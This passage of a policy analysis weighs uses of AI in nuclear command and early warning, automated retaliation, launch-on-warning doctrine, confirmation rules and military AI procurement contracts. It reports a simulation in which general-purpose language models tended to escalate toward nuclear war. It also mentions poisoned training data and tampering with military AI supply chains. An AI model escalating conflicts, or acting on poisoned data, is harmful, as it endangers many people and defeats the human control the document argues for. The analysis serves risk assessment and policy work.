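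Lin and the workshop disagree with McDonnell and colleagues because they count different things as risk. Lin and the workshop were mainly concerned with AI failures, while McDonnell and colleagues also considered what happens when maintenance tools work and more missiles are ready to fire. An ordered strike would then be less likely to fail, which McDonnell and colleagues count as a reduction in nuclear risk, but they could not predict how this would affect a leader's willingness to escalate. Any effect on escalation is remote from inadvertent use, so a ministry worried about inadvertent use can reasonably put most maintenance tools near the bottom of its list.

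Mistakes by AI maintenance tools would usually be an inconvenience, but they could be much worse in the warning system itself. A faulty chip caused the false warnings of June 1980, and a model might pass such a chip as healthy after engineers had stopped running their own tests. A ministry should therefore sort maintenance tools by the equipment they cover. Commercial experience probably carries over better to maintenance than to most nuclear uses, since trucks and generators break down for the same reasons on a missile base as elsewhere, but parts found only in missiles have fewer recorded failures to learn from.

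Experts disagree more about **using AI to combine early-warning data**. Participants in the 2025 workshop listed early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they had in mind the rule-based software that the United States already runs. They saw more risk in generative AI, which produces new text or images. More than 60 people attended a second event a year later, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records their concern that using AI to integrate early-warning data could make accidental error more likely.

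McDonnell and colleagues think fusion could raise or lower the risk. Their main worry is that nearly all the available training data come from peacetime. Moving missile launchers might be routine in peacetime but mean something quite different during a war, and a model trained on peacetime data may not distinguish the two.

Lin argues that an AI asked to integrate all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test scenario of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic scenario includes everything the sensors would report. That depends on where the AI gets its data. The satellites and radars had detected nothing that day, but a model that read only NORAD's computers would not have had that information. A model that also had direct feeds from the sensors would have received conflicting data and might have alerted someone to the conflict.

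Saltini's variables suit this case best because they include the equipment around the model. In her example, an opaque image-recognition model used in early warning would be very risky if nothing verified its output. It could be beneficial if another system did the same job alongside it and engineers had largely dealt with hallucinations and hacking. A ministry could therefore approve a fusion model as an addition to the existing software but refuse it as a replacement.

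**A language model that drafts options for the leader** worries nearly everyone. The 2025 workshop put decision support in its higher-risk group, and participants in 2026 thought it could present extreme risks. Saltini cites a simulation in which five language models tended to escalate conflicts. One model's stated reason for moving towards nuclear war was that it just wanted peace. She notes that the researchers used the models without modifying them and that developers could probably train this tendency out of them. The simulation shows that a ministry can't assume a general-purpose model will be cautious, but it doesn't show how often a specialised model would err.

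McDonnell and colleagues make the best case for training a model to avoid escalation. They believe that most of President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and that two officials, Adlai Stevenson and George Ball, helped avert it by arguing against military action. Such advisers may not be present in the next crisis, and the model could make sure that a leader hears alternatives to military action. But Kennedy knew Stevenson and his views. A leader who doesn't know that engineers have trained the model to favour restraint can't allow for that bias, and might stop trusting the model altogether after finding out.

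The time available to check a model's output also matters. Staff could spend months reviewing options that a model drafted in peacetime, and reject most of them, but in a crisis they might have only a few minutes. Lin draws this distinction for choosing targets, and participants in the 2025 workshop likewise worried less about output that people can validate without time pressure. A ministry could therefore treat drafting options as two separate uses, allowing it for war planning and forbidding it once a warning has come in.

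### The case for a ban or moratorium

A ministry could ban the riskiest uses. The Federation of American Scientists recommended this in 2025 for the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority. A wider ban would cover any learned model that assesses an attack or advises the leader during one. A moratorium would ban the same uses only until the models met an agreed condition, such as a numerical reliability target.

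Supporters of a ban can argue that testing cannot settle whether these tools are safe, because there is no record of nuclear wars to test them on, and that automation bias weakens the human check on their output. Waiting would also have few drawbacks at present. Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and that a change of doctrine might give leaders more time at less risk. The Federation wants officials to compare such alternatives before they adopt AI. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a requirement for "meaningful" human control, which every office can interpret for itself.

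A ban on "AI" could outlaw rule-based warning software that has worked for decades, so the ban would have to specify machine-learning models, or particular kinds of them.

Lin's larger objection is that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines under construction, but they can't show what code a computer is running. Inspectors would not help much either, since a determined state could disguise what its code was for.

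This is a serious problem for a treaty against using AI to hunt submarines, for example, because a state that cheated would gain an advantage over one that complied. It matters much less for a ban on AI in a state's own warning system. A model that misleads the American president endangers the United States whatever software Russia uses, so the United States would benefit from keeping such a model out of its warning system even if Russia did not do the same. Lin accepts that states can reduce this kind of risk through their own restraint. The better argument against a national ban is that AI might prevent some mistakes that people and older software make now.

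### The case for integration with safeguards

Existing warning systems have mistaken the moon, sunlit clouds and a research rocket for possible attacks. Supporters of integration can therefore argue that AI only has to do better than the systems it is added to. McDonnell and colleagues think AI could give leaders more time in a crisis. They say carrying out a launch order takes 5 to 15 minutes of the half hour before an intercontinental missile lands. AI might detect preparations for an attack before any launch, describe an attack faster once it begins, and get orders to the crews sooner. It might also warn commanders if a routine exercise would cross an opponent's red line.

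The most persuasive of these benefits comes before the final half hour. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, senior officials learned of Soviet forces on the island at least 36 hours after an American aircraft had photographed them. Software that cut that delay to two hours would have given Kennedy's advisers more than an extra day, and analysts would still have had time to look at the photographs themselves. Most of Lin's conditions hold in that case.

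The case for using AI to speed up the last few minutes before a launch is weaker. McDonnell and colleagues suggest systems that send launch orders directly from leaders to crews and validate them faster. This could give a leader a few more minutes to think, but it would also leave fewer people who might notice a problem and less time to call back a mistaken order. One speaker at the 2026 roundtable argued that delay is useful because diplomacy between people is slow and tends towards restraint. McDonnell and colleagues also warn that these applications could backfire if a military implements them poorly. Using AI to provide early information that somebody can check is easier to defend than using it to remove a step from the launch process.

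### The case for automated retaliation

A few writers want more automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's argument that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter a nuclear attack. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it thought it could kill the president and cut communications before any order went out. If retaliation would follow anyway, striking first would gain it nothing. This argument is hard to reconcile with Lin's statement that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, unless the proposed system leaves that decision to a person.

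The strongest argument for automated launch is that it could reduce the risk of inadvertent use. A leader who is certain of retaliation has less reason to launch on warning and can wait to see whether the warning is real. McDonnell and colleagues make a similar point about launchers and communications that can survive an attack, though they do not argue for automated launch.

Supporters point to a precedent in Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system, who still had to decide whether to launch. McDonnell and colleagues write that the Russian system reportedly allows some automated operations, that questions remain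 about how it works, and that Russian military writers insist on keeping humans in the loop.

Perimeter is therefore a precedent for delegating authority to a person under narrow conditions, but a poor precedent for letting software launch nuclear weapons. It never caused a war, but as with the false alarms, that is weak evidence of safety. Perimeter also used fixed rules, and Schwartz and Horowitz think a machine-learning version would be riskier because people might not understand how it reached its decisions.

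McDonnell and colleagues describe how a modern system for automated retaliation could fail. In their scenario, an AI transfers launch authority to the most senior surviving official who can still reach the forces. It malfunctions while the real leaders are alive, and a second system automatically sends launch orders. Nuclear weapons would then be used without authorisation, with little time to stop it. Missile submarines can also reassure a state that it could retaliate, because they are hard to find and so can survive a first strike, and they leave the decision to people. Lin warns that AI and better sensors may make submarines easier to find, which would somewhat strengthen the case for automation. For now, submarines provide much of the same benefit without the added risk.

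Automation could also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 sitting members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens to read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if the alliance intervenes. In some versions, assigned at random, an automated system would carry out the threat if Russian sensors detected the intervention. Respondents who read those versions found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz qualify the result in their heading, writing that automation "works" only "to some extent".

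Random assignment makes it likely that the automation caused the difference, and few experiments include so many serving politicians. But the respondents answered a survey in safety, and most MPs would have little say in what Britain did in such a crisis. The experiment also measured what people believe about a threat, not how often an automated system would fire by mistake or how operators would behave around one.

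The findings show why a government might be tempted to automate nuclear launch, and Schwartz and Horowitz interpret them the same way. They call automated launch incredibly dangerous and think most leaders are unlikely to adopt it. The threat is credible because nobody can call off the launch, but that also means nobody could correct a false detection. Russian sensors would also have to recognise a NATO intervention, which is harder to define than a missile in flight. Troops moving into Poland for an exercise could look much like one.

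### AI that nobody classed as nuclear

All these methods start from a list of nuclear tasks, but AI can also influence nuclear decisions through uses that are not on the list. Shanahan describes how an AI-assisted assessment can reach a nuclear briefing without anyone there knowing that AI was involved. Participants in the 2025 workshop were similarly concerned that, because conventional and nuclear forces share many systems, a model bought for one purpose could come to be used for another as people got used to having it.

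In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists used the term "function creep" for a support tool's move into more sensitive work without a new review. Suppose an agency buys a model to sort satellite images so that analysts see the interesting ones first, which the Federation considers a lower-risk use. Analysts then start relying on it to detect whether missile launchers have left their bases. In a crisis, someone puts its count of missing launchers on a slide for the president. The model hasn't been reviewed again because its software hasn't changed. The Federation wants agencies to create "firebreaks" that would prevent this by requiring a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation.

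Some AI tools are close to nuclear decisions from the start. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes the spread of AI into "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop enemy missiles before they take off. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for a decision-making platform. One of the company's products reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, leaving about 7,000 wrong, or 19 a day.

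The overall accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a tool can warn of nuclear attack, because the tool could be right about thousands of routine events and wrong every time it predicted a launch. Rhombus officials say their software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. If so, it is a good example of AI reducing the risk, but the account comes from the company. The New Republic infers the software's nuclear role mostly from contracts and statements, and documents no case of a prediction reaching a leader during a nuclear crisis.

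A ministry could find such tools by working backwards from the leader's briefing. For each item in it, staff would trace the sensors, models and analysts behind it, then sort the models by the decision they inform, regardless of which office owns them. This would be slow, since the American NC3 system alone has more than 200 components. But it would have caught the satellite-image model, which a list of nuclear systems would have missed.

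Tracing information doesn't prevent AI from alarming the other side. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy's leaders may think a nuclear attack is beginning. McDonnell and colleagues describe a similar danger from AI-guided conventional missiles that can find and destroy mobile nuclear launchers. In both cases, a foreign leader could misread the situation even if the AI works perfectly and is separate from its owner's nuclear command. The ministry would therefore have to ask its nuclear planners to review conventional AI weapons as well, and to consider how each weapon would look to an enemy who doesn't know what targets it has been ordered to attack.

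## Changing doctrine to give leaders more time

Some of the AI tools a ministry approves will eventually be wrong, however carefully it sorts them. Doctrine affects how much harm such an error can do. A leader who has to answer a warning within minutes may launch on a false one before anyone finds the fault. Doctrine that lets the leader wait gives the error time to become obvious when no warheads land.

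Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, applies this reasoning to machine learning. He expects states to put learned models into NC3 because the models offer benefits and no state wants to fall behind. He also thinks the models will have flaws that engineers may not remove in time. Developers will have to train them largely on simulated data. A model can also absorb its trainers' biases, so one built by people who expect aggression might treat a rival's routine activity as preparation for an attack. Staff could easily miss these failures because a wrong output would look much like a right one.

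Rautenbach proposes "a policy answer for a technical problem". States would move away from launch on warning, or de-alert their silo-based missiles by making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch them. Some of his evidence is dated. He cites a game-playing system that failed when researchers added a pixel or two to the screen, and newer models cope better with such changes. His remedy doesn't rely on that example, because extra time can help even with a fault that nobody predicted. But new evidence has to arrive in that time. A leader who spends an extra hour looking at the same model's output may only become more convinced of an attack that isn't happening.

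The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), a meeting of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in Chicago, called on nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether their information is reliable and whether using force is wise. It also called for human control over nuclear command and for at least two people to be involved in any decision to use nuclear force. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), a declaration from a later meeting at the Vatican, is more specific about posture and calls for lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning. Neither declaration explains how a ministry would make these changes, but former officers and academics have worked out more of the detail.

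### Ending launch on warning, and de-alerting

The US government calls its version of launch on warning "launch under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) dates the policy to 1979, when American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy land-based missiles and command posts before anyone responded. Planners estimated that the launch sequence would take at least five of the 30 minutes available, leaving at most 25 minutes for everything before it.

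In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT argue for dropping the option to launch under attack. In their view, only a detonation proves that a nuclear attack is under way. Satellites and radars can confirm that missiles are in flight, but they can't show whether the warheads are armed. Russia has run test flights from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps missiles in silos, so an accidental launch from there might involve an unarmed missile. Montoya and Kemp add that waiting would not increase the number of warheads that land on the United States. This is true of warheads already in flight, though a faster response might destroy some missiles that Russia had held back.

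A ministry would end its reliance on launch on warning by removing prompt launch from its war plans and from the options it briefs to the leader, and by rehearsing how to respond after an attack. Three former heads of STRATCOM have called for the United States to abandon the policy, and Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama wanted to reduce or eliminate the capability. But the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept it, while stating that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response".

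Falcone and colleagues argue that keeping the option is harmful even if the United States doesn't rely on it. A president who has the option must decide before the missiles land whether to use it, and letting the deadline pass is also a decision. Removing the option would therefore reduce the pressure even on a president who never meant to use it.

De-alerting is a stronger measure because it prevents a quick launch even if the leader wants one. Crews could store warheads away from the missiles, remove a part that a missile needs, or block the silo lids. In January 1984, when a faulty guidance computer made a Minuteman missile appear to be starting its own launch sequence, American security forces followed an existing emergency procedure and parked a truck on top of the silo. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, wants the United States and Russia to take their weapons off "prompt-launch"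 postures, and points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, has proposed a milder version, in which states keep their forces off alert most of the time. This would deal with false alarms in peacetime but would do much less in a crisis, when the forces would be back on alert and leaders would be more willing to believe a warning.

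### A delayed order that the president can cancel

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, wants to give the president another option instead of taking one away. Winnefeld (2019) calls this option "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. On receiving a warning, the president could order submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles to respond a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before the response began. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order.

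Winnefeld sets out four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Holding back during a false alarm is only a close call, and responding to a real attack is what the forces are for. The two disasters are launching in response to a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack because the president was unsure. A president who thinks the only choices are immediate launch and doing nothing is more likely to cause one of these disasters, and a delayed order makes both less likely.

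Falcone and colleagues adapt the idea to machine learning. They imagine a US Space Force sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a missile warning, using software that no longer lets him see the raw data. People have come to trust the software too much because of its long, quiet record. Under the delayed-order policy, he could report the warning and keep checking it, and a correction an hour later would still be in time. The response would wait for more evidence, such as agreement from additional sensors or a confirmed impact.

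A delayed launch order could still be carried out by mistake. Winnefeld thinks this would require a false warning, a presidential order based on it, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or an incapacitated president with no successor at hand. He considers the odds minuscule, as they would be if these events were independent. But Falcone and colleagues describe an attacker who causes several of them together by faking a warning on more than one system, then cutting communications after the president gives the order. They expect the delay to give officials time to find another way to send the cancellation. A ministry that adopted delayed orders would therefore have to protect and practise the cancellation as carefully as the launch order.

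The proposal's bigger weakness where AI is concerned is that Winnefeld would still allow an immediate launch if the president was certain of the attack. Automation bias can create false certainty, and a president convinced by a high-confidence but mistaken assessment would see no reason to choose the delayed option. The proposal would therefore help only a president who had doubts, unless it made delay compulsory.

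### Confirmation through a channel that shares no AI

A state that kept prompt launch could still forbid launching on an AI-generated assessment alone. Falcone and colleagues come close to this when they ask for more sensors or a confirmed impact. The rule's effect would depend on how it defined "alone", because if an officer who had seen only the model's output counted as a second source, almost any launch would comply. A stricter rule would require confirmation through a channel that shares no AI component with the one that produced the assessment.

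An illustrative calculation shows why sharing matters. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises one false alarm a year, then 1,000 years would bring an average of 0.99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real would be 0.99 divided by 1,000.99, or about 0.1 per cent. Attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms would be false, even though the system detects nearly every attack.

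An independent second sensor that also detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000, would let through only one of the 1,000 false alarms. Of the 0.99 real alarms, it would let through about 0.98. A confirmed alarm would therefore mean an attack 0.98 times out of 1.98, or about 49 per cent of the time.

Finally, both sensors might send their data through the same AI model. If the model mistakes a research rocket's plume for an attack in the satellite data, it may well make the same mistake with the radar data. The second channel might then wrongly confirm 1 false alarm in 10, letting through 100 false alarms instead of one. The chance that a confirmed alarm means an attack would fall to 0.98 out of 100.98, or about 1 per cent.

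In both cases the president would hear that two sensors agree, but the attack is about as likely as not to be real if the channels are independent, and almost certainly not real if they share a model.

AI might also reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The last two rows of the table assume that such software cuts false alarms from one a year to one every ten years.

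| Warning system | Real alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms that get through | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Independent second sensor | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Second sensor shares the AI model | 0.98 | 100 | 1% |
| Fewer false alarms, shared model | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| Fewer false alarms, independent second sensor | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |

In this example, software that removes nine out of ten false alarms leaves the state worse off if it makes the two channels fail together, but using it in only one channel is a large improvement.

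The example's error rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for any second sensor, because some false alarms begin with a real rocket that both sensors correctly detect. The chance of attack also rises in a crisis. If it were 1 in 10 a year, a confirmed alarm from the system with the shared model would be more believable, but it would still be false about half the time, which is a terrible basis for a launch.

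Some experts oppose keeping AI out of parts of the warning system. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and would restrict only its role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The confirmation rule would allow most of what he wants, because AI could run throughout the first channel. The second channel could use the existing rule-based software and give officers access to the raw data. A second learned model would be a weaker check, because two models trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes.

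Requiring confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If two channels each detect 99 per cent of attacks, both will detect only about 98 per cent. An enemy could also disable one of them. Montoya and Kemp ask what would happen if ground-based lasers blinded the warning satellites, so that no alert could meet the two-sensor requirement. A president relying on prompt launch would have to waive the requirement or risk losing the silos. Insisting on confirmation would cause much smaller losses if the president could wait for impact, so the rule is easier to keep under a slower doctrine.

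### Requiring a second official to agree

The American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. The Nobel Laureate Assembly wants every nuclear-armed state to adopt a "two-person rule", under which at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force. For the rule to require more than consultation, the forces would have to reject any order that a second official, such as the vice-president, had not also authenticated.

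*No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article, makes a narrower proposal. The president would consult a small group of senior cabinet members and legislators when possible, and Congress would require by law that its leaders be consulted before the first use of a nuclear weapon, possibly with an exception for a truly imminent nuclear attack.

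With that exception, the law would do little to prevent inadvertent use, because a false warning looks like an imminent attack. It would mainly restrain a president who wanted to start a nuclear war. The laureates' rule has no such exception, but it would be hard to follow in the few minutes available. Winnefeld points out that advisers may be hard to find during an attack. The state would also need a long list of substitutes so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing either of two people.

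Even when the second official is available, they may add little. If both people read the same AI-generated summary, the same error could mislead them both, so their agreement is weak confirmation that the summary is right. The rule would be more useful if the second official had a separate source of information, such as a direct line to officers who can read the raw sensor data. A later section covers the evidence on whether two people check a machine better than one.

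### The case for keeping prompt launch

Adam Lowther, who has also argued for an American dead hand, and Air Force officer Derek Williams replied to Montoya and Kemp in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. They say the option is mainly meant to deter an attack, because an enemy can't be sure the silos it hits will still hold missiles. Russia would have to fire enough warheads at the start to destroy every silo, because any missile it missed might be launched in return.

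Lowther and Williams argue that if the missiles were de-alerted, Russia could attack in waves. It could strike some silos, use satellites to see which had survived, and strike again while American crews were still getting their missiles ready. They don't think submarines and bombers solve this problem, because only some of the submarines are at sea at any time, cruise missiles could hit the rest in port, and the bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. They also expect an attack to begin with attempts to blind the warning satellites and disrupt command.

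De-alerting could also rush the decisions it is meant to slow down. In a serious crisis, each side would have a reason to put its missiles back on alert before the other did. Either side might see the other's crews at work in satellite images and take this as preparation for a first strike.

Montoya and Kemp's main reply is that enough silos would survive. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, with one, two or three warheads aimed at each, or with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. They ran each attack 10,000 times and assumed that no Russian missile failed. The smallest attack left about 205 American missiles and the largest about 102. If the United States launched all 400 missiles before impact, they estimate that about 300 would go to Russia's silos and nuclear bases, leaving 100 for other targets. After the largest attack, Russia would already have used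 the weapons at those silos and bases, so all 102 surviving missiles could go to other targets.

The comparison applies only if Russia fires nearly everything it has. Lowther and Williams wrote in 2023, when Russia had just suspended the New START arms control treaty, and they expected any attack to follow a Russian build-up that the simulation did not include. The simulation also counted missiles but did not model whether anyone would be left to order their launch. Winnefeld thinks it would be very hard to get a usable order from a successor if the president died first. A state that intends to wait therefore needs command posts and communications, as well as weapons, that can survive an attack.

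The argument about attacks in waves is persuasive against de-alerting, but much less so against waiting for impact. If American missiles stayed on alert, the first detonations would confirm the attack, and the surviving missiles could be launched before the second wave arrived. There would also be no race to re-alert them. Lowther and Williams say that only de-alerting would show a real commitment to ending the option. That matters for convincing Russia, but the United States can lower its risk of launching by mistake whether or not Russia believes the commitment.

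Submarines strengthen the case for waiting. Lowther and Williams accept that submarines are survivable once they reach deep water, so Russia could not expect to escape retaliation by destroying the silos. A de-alerting agreement could also leave submarines on patrol, so neither side would gain much by re-alerting its silo missiles first.

The two sides also disagree about what the false alarms show. Lowther and Williams compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes but another has always covered them. Falcone and colleagues use the same comparison to argue against prompt launch. They argue that time pressure lines up the holes by encouraging everyone to trust the warning. Safeguards protect well only if they have different weaknesses, and several that shared an AI model would also share its weaknesses. The older systems that produced the good record did not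 have that problem.

For the United States, ending reliance on launch on warning while keeping the missiles on alert seems easier to defend than de-alerting them. It protects less against a leader who changes course under pressure, but it avoids both the attack in waves and the race. Lowther and Williams agree with Montoya and Kemp that a state is better off with forces that can survive a first strike, so that nobody has to decide on incomplete information. But Lowther and Williams don't think the United States has such forces yet, and they would build mobile missiles and more buried facilities and disperse bombers on nuclear alert.

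### Whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles

The reply that submarines will survive assumes that the enemy cannot find them. Lowther and Williams say that faster computers are making satellite surveillance easier to analyse, and that underwater drones and better sonar are making submarines harder to hide. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a personal blog post, pimpale makes the bolder claim that AI-assisted research could make it practical for a state to disable almost all of an opponent's silos, mobile launchers and submarines at once. This is a forecast about weapons that nobody has built. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that American submarines are becoming vulnerable, and say that the United States could reinstate launch on warning if that changed.

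An attacker would have to track every submarine on patrol and destroy them all before any fired. AI could help sort the data, but the attacker would still need sensors across whole oceans and weapons within range. Mobile missiles on land may be easier to find because satellites can photograph the roads, although crews can hide the missiles or use decoys.

A leader might lose confidence in these forces long before an enemy could destroy them, and then return to launch on warning during a crisis, when doing so would be most dangerous. A ministry that wanted to keep that option would do better to set out in peacetime what evidence of vulnerability would justify using it.

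China already has more reason than the United States to worry about its ability to retaliate. It keeps one of its six Type 094 submarines on patrol at all times, but according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, these are far noisier than American or Russian submarines and probably would not survive. The same analysis suggests that China's silos add little to its ability to retaliate unless it adopts launch on warning and improves its warning system, which has only three satellites.

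The American case for waiting therefore doesn't apply to China. Better American tools for hunting submarines and mobile launchers could also make the United States less safe in one respect, because they might push China into launching on warning. The safety of American cities would then depend on a new Chinese warning system not making mistakes.

### Whether leaders would use the extra time well

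No public experiment has measured whether leaders make fewer mistakes when they have more time to judge a nuclear warning. The closest thing to direct evidence may be Winnefeld's impression from watching many exercises. He thinks it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in the vital minutes around a decision. Few people are better placed to judge, but he gives no error rates, and an uncertain president may still decide correctly.

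The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 give some support to waiting, since staff identified the errors within minutes by checking other sources. A fault in a machine-learning model might take longer to find, especially if officers could no longer see the raw data. Waiting until impact would still reveal a false alarm, because no warheads would explode, however long the fault took to find and however poorly leaders thought under stress. The benefit of a few more minutes before impact is much less certain because it depends on both.

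Mineiro and other supporters of AI hope it will provide those minutes without any change in doctrine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, thinks well-applied AI could give leaders more time to decide, when they may now have less than 20 minutes. But a state can also use faster information to act sooner. According to Agahi, the US military used AI to identify potential targets during the 2026 war with Iran and greatly reduced targeting time. Commanders in an air campaign have more reason to hurry than a president deciding whether to retaliate, so this example shows only that a military may choose speed over more time to decide.

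Nuclear planners could make a similar choice and use AI predictions for the "left of launch" operations that The New Republic describes. An extra hour of warning would then give them time to strike first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that any government will let machines launch nuclear weapons, but lists machine speed among the ways AI makes a war started by humans more likely.

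A ministry that wants leaders to have the time would have to reserve it in its procedures. For example, staff could brief the leader as soon as an alert came in but wait to ask for a decision until the independent channel had reported. This rule would be easy to follow in exercises, but in a real crisis an adviser might urge the leader to break it, particularly if prompt launch remained an option and the missiles seemed to be ten minutes away.

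## Vetting suppliers and writing contracts

Requiring confirmation through a second channel that shares no AI with the first only works if the ministry knows what each channel contains. Two companies could sell it warning tools that rely on the same general-purpose model or were trained on the same simulated attacks. The tools' output would not reveal this in peacetime, when both correctly report that nothing is happening. The ministry has to ask suppliers about their models and training data before it buys, and the contract must require them to answer and to report any later changes.

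### What the contract has to settle

American rules on buying military AI come mainly from two recent documents. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write standards for the AI it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets conditions for suppliers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (*S. 4656*, 2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, would add further rules. None of this binds Britain or France, which buy under their own procurement law, but their nuclear commands would have to settle the same points.

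| Contract term | Fiscal 2026 act or NSPM-11 | Gillibrand's bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data and code | Act bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and orders security rules for contractors | Supplier reports poisoned data or a compromised supply chain |
| Changes to the model | NSPM-11: no material change without government approval | Supplier reports unauthorised changes |
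| Inspection and testing | Act orders an assessment framework by June 2027 | Realistic testing before use |
| Notice of faults | NSPM-11 puts no duty on suppliers | Within 72 hours or 7 days |
| Permitted uses | NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance but does not mention nuclear weapons | Senior official approves high-consequence uses |
| Supplier's liability | NSPM-11 does not address it | Makes officials accountable, not suppliers |
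| Power to withdraw | NSPM-11: supplier must not be able to disable the system | Officials can pause or shut it down |

The ban on foreign AI is the simplest of these rules to apply, but a supplier's nationality is weak evidence of whether someone has tampered with its product. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn that many defence contractors have weak security. Their example is the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used American software. They also cite Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. The 2026 act therefore also requires a security policy covering poisoned training data and counterfeit parts.

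Nobody can check all the data used to train a large general-purpose model. But a buyer of nuclear systems could require the supplier to name the model a product is built on and to show all the data and simulations used to adapt it. This would reveal many of the parts that two warning channels share.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but it does not define a material change or name the office that approves one. A programme manager with no nuclear experience could therefore approve a change to software that feeds a warning centre. A nuclear contract could close both gaps by treating every change as material and naming the nuclear command's engineers as the approvers.

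The assessment framework in the 2026 act has a different gap. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. They worry that some of the most consequential systems may have only a few users. The threshold would include software for booking travel but could easily exclude a tool for the watch officers in a warning centre.

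Gillibrand's bill would base the decision on consequences instead. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve each high-consequence application in writing, after testing and a review of its known failure modes. The bill defines these applications to include any use relating to NC3, but the list of uses that the Pentagon must designate includes only AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch or detonation. The secretary of defence might therefore be able to leave out software that fuses warning data, which is more likely than either of those uses to contribute to inadvertent nuclear use.

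The bill is also the most specific of the three texts about reporting faults. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report theft, tampering or a compromised supply chain, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. These deadlines suit an investigation but are far too slow for software in a live warning chain, so a nuclear contract would need a direct line from the supplier to the watch floor. The reporting duty would apply only to suppliers of "frontier" models, meaning large or general-purpose ones that the secretary designates, so a small company selling a specialised missile classifier might not have to report anything to the Pentagon.

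US policy on permitted uses of AI has recently become less clear. A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency writes in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that a 2024 presidential memorandum explicitly prohibited AI-controlled nuclear launches. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The government may have restored the prohibition in a classified annex that NSPM-11 ordered, and Congress's statement about "positive human actions" in the act for fiscal year 2025 still stands. A buyer who wants the prohibition to bind a particular system would do well to write it into that system's contract.

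Liability clauses are less useful here than in most contracts, because no supplier could pay for the damage from a nuclear war. They might still influence conduct in smaller matters, for example by making a company pay for retesting if it hid a known fault. Unlimited liability would probably drive suppliers away without improving the software.

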